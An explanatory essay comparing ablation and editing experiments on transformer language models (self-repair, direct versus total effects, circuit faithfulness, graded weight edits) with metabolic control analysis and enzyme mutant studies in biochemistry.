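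Part of the problem may be how Drori switched parts off. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori concedes that using averages might have been more faithful, but the circuits would have needed around 100 parts for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Removing parts also shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then magnifies what remains, so a few weak contributions can look strong. Freezing the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits larger. On the same-gender sentences, it improved the circuits' performance in the largest model but worsened it in a smaller one.

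Drori attributes the unfaithful circuits to the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition agreed, saying that in a large enough network the search can reach almost any result by removing important parts whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommended removing random or adversarial subsets instead, with limits on the adversary so that it can't exploit random noise.

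### Telling sufficiency from use

A circuit is sufficient in isolation if it produces the right output when researchers switch off or remove everything else. MinD and MinE pass this test, and so does the six-piece circuit for "her". To show that the full system works the same way, researchers need evidence from the system with its other parts in place.

Removing the circuit from the intact network is one way to get such evidence, as Shilov and colleagues did with their six neurons for "an". But a circuit can pass both this test and the test in isolation and still be a poor description. Drori's pronoun circuit contains value signals that the full model probably uses, so removing them would probably harm the model too. The circuit still misrepresents how the head selects the name, because it leaves out the attention pattern.

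Comparing intermediate values can expose an error like this. Teusink and colleagues learned from the concentration of FBP that their model was wrong internally, though its glucose consumption was nearly right, and Drori learned of a similar error from the attention patterns. Such comparisons are much easier to make in a network than in a cell. A mismatch is strong evidence that a circuit does not accurately describe the full model, provided the compared values matter to the output.

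Testing a circuit under new conditions is a further check, especially when the circuit predicts a failure that nobody would otherwise expect. The bracket-counting circuit predicted such a failure on long lists, so it is better supported than the quotation-mark circuit, even though the quotation-mark circuit is simpler. A sudden supply of glucose tested the yeast model in the same way, and the model was still wrong about the two early intermediates.

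Drori expects the attribution graphs that researchers make with transcoders to be more faithful than these circuits, because the way researchers trim the graphs doesn't directly reward a correct output. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason for caution. It used a toy network with known workings to study a type of transcoder whose features can write to several later layers at once. Suppose that in the network, feature A activates B, and B activates C. The transcoder can represent this as a direct link from A to C, which gives the same output in fewer steps. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this shortcut, because B no longer has to be active. The direct link implies that suppressing B would not affect C, but in the network itself it would. The study also found preliminary signs of such discrepancies in real language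 models.

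## What does altering one part show about its role in the whole?

Biochemists and interpretability researchers often study a part by weakening or removing it and measuring what changes. The results are easy to misread because the rest of the system adjusts. Halving an enzyme may barely slow its pathway, and removing an attention head may barely change a model's output, even if the part contributed a lot before it was altered. Biochemists have had a theory of this problem since the 1970s, and interpretability researchers have recently begun to measure the same kind of adjustment.

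### How enzymes share control of a pathway

In *The Control of Flux*, Kacser and Burns (1973) distinguished an enzyme's own response to a change from the whole pathway's response. Their approach became the basis of metabolic control analysis.

Elasticity describes the enzyme on its own. An experimenter sets the surrounding molecules to their concentrations in the cell, changes the concentration of one slightly while holding the others fixed, and divides the percentage change in the enzyme's rate by the percentage change in that concentration. If 1% more inhibitor slows the enzyme by 5%, the elasticity is −5.

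The flux control coefficient describes the working pathway. The experimenter changes the amount of one enzyme slightly, waits for all the concentrations to settle, and calculates

control coefficient = % change in flux / % change in enzyme

A pathway's response to an inhibitor is the inhibitor's effect on its target enzyme multiplied by that enzyme's control coefficient. If 1% more inhibitor lowers the enzyme's activity by 5%, and the control coefficient is 0.1, the flux falls by only 0.5%. Kacser and Burns therefore warn that test-tube studies of an inhibitor can mislead anyone who doesn't know the control coefficient of its target.

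A two-step pathway shows why the two responses differ. Suppose the starting material stays at a concentration of 10 and the end product at 0. If both reactions are reversible and neither enzyme is near saturation, each step behaves like an electrical resistor. The step's rate is the drop in concentration across it divided by its resistance, and doubling the amount of enzyme halves the resistance. With resistances of 1 and 9, the flux is 10/(1 + 9) = 1, and the intermediate between the two steps settles at a concentration of 9.

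Halving the first enzyme raises its resistance to 2 and at first halves its rate. But the second enzyme keeps using up the intermediate, whose concentration falls from 9 to about 8.2. The concentration drop across the first enzyme therefore grows from 1 to about 1.8, which makes up for most of the loss, and the flux settles at 10/11, only 9% below its original value. Halving the second enzyme instead would lower the flux by 47%. With the concentrations held fixed, halving either enzyme halves its own rate, so equally large local effects can change the flux through the whole pathway by very different amounts.

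For very small changes, the two enzymes' control coefficients are 0.1 and 0.9, their shares of the total resistance. These add up to one, and Kacser and Burns proved that this holds for pathways of any complexity. If every enzyme increases by 1%, every reaction speeds up by 1%. The concentrations of the intermediates don't change, because their production and use remain balanced, so the flux rises by exactly 1%. For small changes, this rise is the sum of the individual enzymes' effects, so their coefficients must sum to one. *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks* adds the condition that fixed concentrations outside the pathway sustain it, with no material flowing in at a fixed rate. In a branched pathway, some coefficients can be negative, because more enzyme in one branch can draw material away from another.

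Biochemists can calculate how enzymes share control from local measurements. In the example, 1% more intermediate speeds up the second reaction by 1% and slows the first by 9%, because it drives the first reaction backwards. Kacser and Burns showed that the control coefficients of two neighbouring enzymes are inversely proportional to the sizes of these responses, called elasticities, so the first enzyme has a ninth of the second's control. The experimenter has to measure the elasticities at the concentrations found in the cell, since they would be different in a convenient buffer.

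Large changes reveal much less about control. This table gives the flux through the same pathway after a reduction in one enzyme:

| Enzyme left | Flux, first enzyme reduced | Flux, second enzyme reduced |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who only deleted enzymes would conclude that the two are equally important. Reducing an enzyme also changes its share of control. At 1% of its normal amount, the first enzyme accounts for 100 of the 109 units of resistance, so its control coefficient rises from 0.1 to 0.92.

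Kacser and Burns describe an experiment of this kind on the mould *Neurospora*, whose cells can contain a mixture of nuclei with working and broken copies of a gene. By varying the mixture, a colleague obtained moulds with different amounts of three enzymes that make the amino acid arginine. The mould needs all three, but each had only a small control coefficient at its normal level. In an annotated reprint of the paper, Kacser and David Fell report that later measurements of control coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.8, with low values the most common. Low coefficients also help explain why most inherited disorders of metabolism are recessive, since people with one working copy of the gene typically have half the normal amount of enzyme but almost the normal flux.

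### Mutants measured in the test tube and in the cell

Biochemists can also alter the enzyme itself. They make a series of mutants, purify each one, measure its constants, and check whether those constants predict what happens in an organism carrying the same mutant. A series is a better test than a single enzyme because one prediction might be right by luck.

*Biophysical principles predict fitness landscapes of drug resistance* (Rodrigues et al., 2016) tested altered versions of dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The study covered every combination of three mutations that make the bacteria resistant, which gave eight versions of the enzyme including the original. It also included DHFR from two other bacteria. For each version, it measured catalytic activity, drug binding, the stability of the folded protein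 and the amount in the cell.

Rodrigues and colleagues predicted the drug's IC50, the concentration that halves the bacteria's growth, with high accuracy from a combination of these molecular properties. No single property was enough to do this. Mutations that weakened drug binding tended to make the enzyme a poorer catalyst and also changed its stability. According to *Development of antibacterial compounds that constrain evolutionary pathways to resistance*, the mutation that gave the most resistance on its own, L28R, raised the enzyme's melting temperature by 6 °C, while the other two made it less stable.

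A simplified calculation shows how the properties combine. Suppose growth halves when DHFR activity falls to a hundredth of normal, and the drug divides activity by 1 + [I]/Ki, as it does when substrate is scarce. The original enzyme reaches that point at a drug concentration of 99 Ki. Now suppose a mutant binds the drug 100 times more weakly, but is a tenth as efficient and half as abundant. Its activity starts at a twentieth of normal, so the drug only has to reduce it fivefold. Growth halves at 400 times the original Ki, so the bacteria are about four times more resistant, although the drug binds 100 times more weakly.

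Real mutants can be limited in the same way. Changes at position 30 of DHFR protect the enzyme from trimethoprim but also make the cell break it down faster. *Proteostasis modulates gene dosage evolution in antibiotic-resistant bacteria* reports that the lower amount of enzyme limits the resistance.

Researchers also cannot safely predict the effect of combined mutations by adding up their separate effects. *High-Order Epistasis in Catalytic Power of Dihydrofolate Reductase* measured kcat, KM and Ki for every combination of six resistance mutations and found strong interactions, some involving several mutations at once. Researchers therefore have to measure a double mutant's constants directly.

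Other genes also affect the result. *Adaptation and compensation in a bacterial gene regulatory network* examined bacteria that had evolved resistance to trimethoprim. Three of the strains had a mutation in the DHFR gene and another that removed the usual inhibition of a regulatory system. Deleting *phoP*, a gene for part of that system, lowered the IC50 nearly tenfold in these strains, even though the deletion left their mutated DHFR genes as they were. The accurate predictions of Rodrigues and colleagues may therefore need adjusting for bacteria with different regulation.

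### Cells that adapt to a missing gene

A cell can also change in response to a knockout. Within seconds, the concentrations around the missing enzyme shift, as they did in the two-step pathway. Over hours, the cell may make more of other enzymes, and over many generations its descendants may acquire mutations that compensate for the missing gene. For example, the final growth rate of the evolved *E. coli* strains that Heckmann and colleagues studied is a poor measure of how much the original bacteria relied on the missing gene.

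Bacteria can partly adapt even to losing an essential enzyme. Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019), in *Adaptation to mutational inactivation of an essential gene*, inactivated one such enzyme, DHFR, by changing one amino acid and let the bacteria evolve. The populations converged on a solution that was easy to evolve but not the best available. To learn what an enzyme did in the original cell, biologists need to measure the effects of losing it before the cells adapt.

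A neural network doesn't evolve or make new parts after a researcher removes one, because its weights stay fixed. But its later layers receive different inputs and respond to them immediately.

### Direct and total effects in a transformer

The direct effect of a head or neuron on an output score is what it adds to the score through the residual stream while every other part is held fixed. The total effect is the change in the score when researchers remove the part and let all later layers respond. The direct effect resembles a rate measured with the surrounding concentrations held fixed, while the total effect resembles the change in flux after those concentrations have settled. The helpfulness of a virtual weight is also based on a total effect, the change in loss when only that weight is removed.

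This comparison with enzymes is an inference, and it doesn't extend to the theorem that control coefficients sum to one, because layers multiply each other's effects, while enzymes in a chain limit each other. In a network with the output w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), for example, raising either weight by 1% raises a positive output by 1%, so the two coefficients sum to two.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named the gap between direct and total effects after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They illustrated it with two toy circuits in which an early part adds 3 to a score. In the first, which they call erasure, a later part always subtracts whatever the early part adds, so the score is 0 with or without the early part. In the second, called self-repair, the later part adds 3 only if the early part is missing, so the score is 3 either way. The early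 part has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0 in both circuits, so removing it can't show which one a model contains.

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more widely in 2024. They attributed part of it to the model's normalisation step and part to a small number of neurons that stop counteracting a head when it is removed. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

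Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, have since accounted for the gap exactly on one task, completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the store. They measured how far the correct name's score was ahead of the repeated name's. Some attention heads retrieve the correct name and raise its score, while later "copy-suppression" heads lower the score of the name that the model is about to predict. After removing retrieval heads, they split the result as follows:

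fall in lead = contribution removed − suppression released − backup − normalisation

Released suppression occurs because the copy-suppression heads have less to suppress once the retrieved name is weaker. Backup is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 of the lost score. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, backup for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest.

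The same thing can happen when heads are damaged but still working. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in a small model, Pythia-410M, to very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. Anyone who looked only at the output would have greatly underestimated the damage.

They then caused roughly equal damage in Pythia models of different sizes and repeated the test while preventing selected backup heads and the copy-suppression heads from responding. The table shows four of the six models.

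| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the two smaller models, the correct name's lead grew slightly. The larger models compensated for much less of the damage, partly because they had less suppression to reduce. In the intact models, suppression equalled about 25% of the correct name's lead at 410 million parameters and 5% at 12 billion.

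*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed heads that help models continue repeated text, and found the most extreme compensation in the larger GPT-2 models. Whether larger models compensate less may therefore depend on the task or the model family.

Removing parts together can expose backups that single removals miss. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one has no effect and removing both has a large one. If the job needs both, removing either does all the damage, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal would give a model a chosen kind of language impairment. In 50 sets of two or more heads, no single head caused the target impairment when removed alone. The method largely guaranteed this by discarding heads that a set didn't need, but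 the result still shows how much a one-at-a-time search could miss.

### Is self-repair a reaction or a standing opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished between the two toy possibilities by changing a signal gradually instead of removing it. They asked four language models to judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that determined the answer.

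They set these neurons to a series of "doses". A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. For each later part, they then measured how much it supported the correct verdict at each dose. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay constant and then jump. A part that always opposes the signal should change steadily, in a straight line:

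contribution = baseline + slope × dose

With a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3, for example, the part contributes −2 in the normal model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at −1. The part appears to compensate as the dose falls, although it follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond −1. Other smooth curves might fit equally well, but a sudden switch would not have produced this pattern.

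The two-step pathway contains a similar constant opposition, though this parallel is an inference. Its intermediate always drives the first reaction partly backwards. Halving the first enzyme lowers the level of the intermediate, which then opposes the reaction less, so the flux recovers without the cell detecting any damage.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights explain self-repair in general. Their evidence is strong for true-or-false verdicts but weaker elsewhere. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three remain unexplained, and the backup that Gupta and colleagues measured could include other mechanisms.

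The dose scale also shows that removing a neuron's activation can be a more extreme intervention than it sounds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. The neutral value is 5, so setting the neuron to zero on a true statement gives a dose of −5, well outside what normally occurs in the model. Replacing the activation with its average over many texts would be closer to neutral here, but it can also give a large dose when the two statements in a pair produce nearly the same activation.

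### Inputs that cancel

Removing one part can also make it look more important than it is, if another part normally cancels its effect. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the position in the text reaches the line-break feature both directly and through attention, and these two inputs normally cancel. Turner and colleagues plotted one input against the other across 271 texts and found a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912.

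With that slope, if the direct input rises by 5, the input through attention typically falls by about 4.97, so their sum stays almost the same. If a researcher removed only the direct path, the feature's input would drop by 5. This would make the feature seem to depend heavily on position, although the two paths together supply little more than a constant. Even the largest combined input was only about 30% of what the feature needed to become active.

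Turner and colleagues found that attention to earlier code, such as the word "public", mainly determines when the feature becomes active. Spaces and other blank characters have direct negative weights, so the feature needs more input from attention to activate on them and responds mostly to line breaks. These negative weights were the useful ones because they kept the feature from activating in the wrong places, but they would appear far down a list sorted by largest positive weight.

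### Removing and editing pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their parameter subcomponents by removing them from the intact model, which makes the results easier to interpret than results from isolated circuits. On the text "< u , v", they removed two subcomponents that promote a closing angle bracket, one in the third MLP layer and one in the fourth.

| Pieces removed | Probability of ">" |
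|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| One | 15.8% |
| The other | 24.3% |
| Both | 4.6% |

Adding the falls in probability would be misleading, because the two separate falls total 69 percentage points, more than the original 54.7%. A better scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The separate removals lower the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32. If those effects add up, removing both should leave a probability of 4.8%, close to the measured 4.6%.

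On this one text, neither piece seems to back up the other. But the piece in the third layer also feeds into the fourth, so some of its effect may pass through the other piece. That overlap would make the effect of altering both smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and it could be cancelling out a backup effect, which would make the joint effect larger.

The tokens a model predicts instead can reveal more than the size of the fall. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the output pieces of the third attention layer at the token "v", the probability of ">" fell to 2%, while ")" rose from 7.9% to 27.9% and "]" from 1.5% to 7.5%. The model evidently still predicted a closing bracket but had lost the information about which kind.

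In the fourth attention layer, removing one piece almost destroyed the prediction, while removing all the others lowered the probability of ">" only to 49.8%. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the important piece mainly sets the typical size of the activations and has no special role in matching brackets. Like a gene knockout that kills the cell, removing this piece shows that it is necessary but not what it does.

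They also edited a piece by hand. Several pieces in the third MLP layer are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely elsewhere. They replaced the writing vector of one of these pieces with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked. They also tried it at several strengths to see how the chance of an "o" traded off against unwanted changes to other predictions.

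For comparison, they fine-tuned small additions to the same weight matrix to do the same job. Fine-tuning on ten examples caused fewer side effects than the manual edit did in the text around emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. Fine-tuning on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both measures.

The manual edit is still good evidence that they understood what the piece does, since they chose the new vector by reasoning, without training examples. They acknowledge that they picked an easy case, in which a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. The later layer may also have caused some of the side effects by responding to the new signal.

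### Has anyone tried a graded series of weight edits?

In a network version of the DHFR experiment, researchers would change a weight by several amounts, predict each result in advance, and then measure the results on real text. Published studies have done parts of this, but the complete experiment may not have been tried. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the strength of an edit and measured its effects, but did not publish numerical predictions beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues did predict results at new strengths, but from lines fitted to other measurements, and they changed activations instead of weights. From the weights alone, they could predict roughly which later parts would respond most strongly (the rank correlations were 0.55 to 0.82), but not whether those parts would oppose the signal or reinforce it.

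Parameter subcomponents would suit the experiment better than virtual weights because researchers can edit subcomponents directly. Turner and colleagues point out that removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original network. For example, changing the vector for the token "IN" to weaken its connection to "utions" would also change its connections to other tokens.

Researchers could begin by choosing a few dozen pieces and multiplying each by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5. The direct effect on an output score, ignoring the final normalisation, would be

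predicted change = (multiplier − 1) × activation × (writing vector · output vector)

If a piece has an activation of 4 and the dot product of the two vectors is 0.5, the piece normally adds 2 to the score. Multiplying the activation by 0.9 should lower the score by 0.2, and multiplying it by 0.5 should lower it by 1. If the measured falls are 0.1 and 0.5, the total effect is half the direct effect at both strengths, which suggests that later layers offset half of the change. If the falls are instead 0.2 and 0.3, the later layers offset only the larger change. Researchers could then hold individual later heads at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did, to find which are responsible.

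Small edits alone would be too easy a test, because researchers can already use the gradient to calculate the total effect of a tiny change on a given text without understanding the network. The predictions would have to cover large edits, or kinds of text that nobody had yet run the model on. For new text, researchers would also have to predict how active each piece would be, much as predicting a mutant enzyme's effect requires knowing how much of it the cell contains.

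Researchers should also edit pieces in pairs, and include control pieces of similar size that they predict, from the weights, will have no effect. The controls would show whether the predictions can distinguish pieces that matter from pieces that don't, since a large enough change to almost any weight will do some damage.
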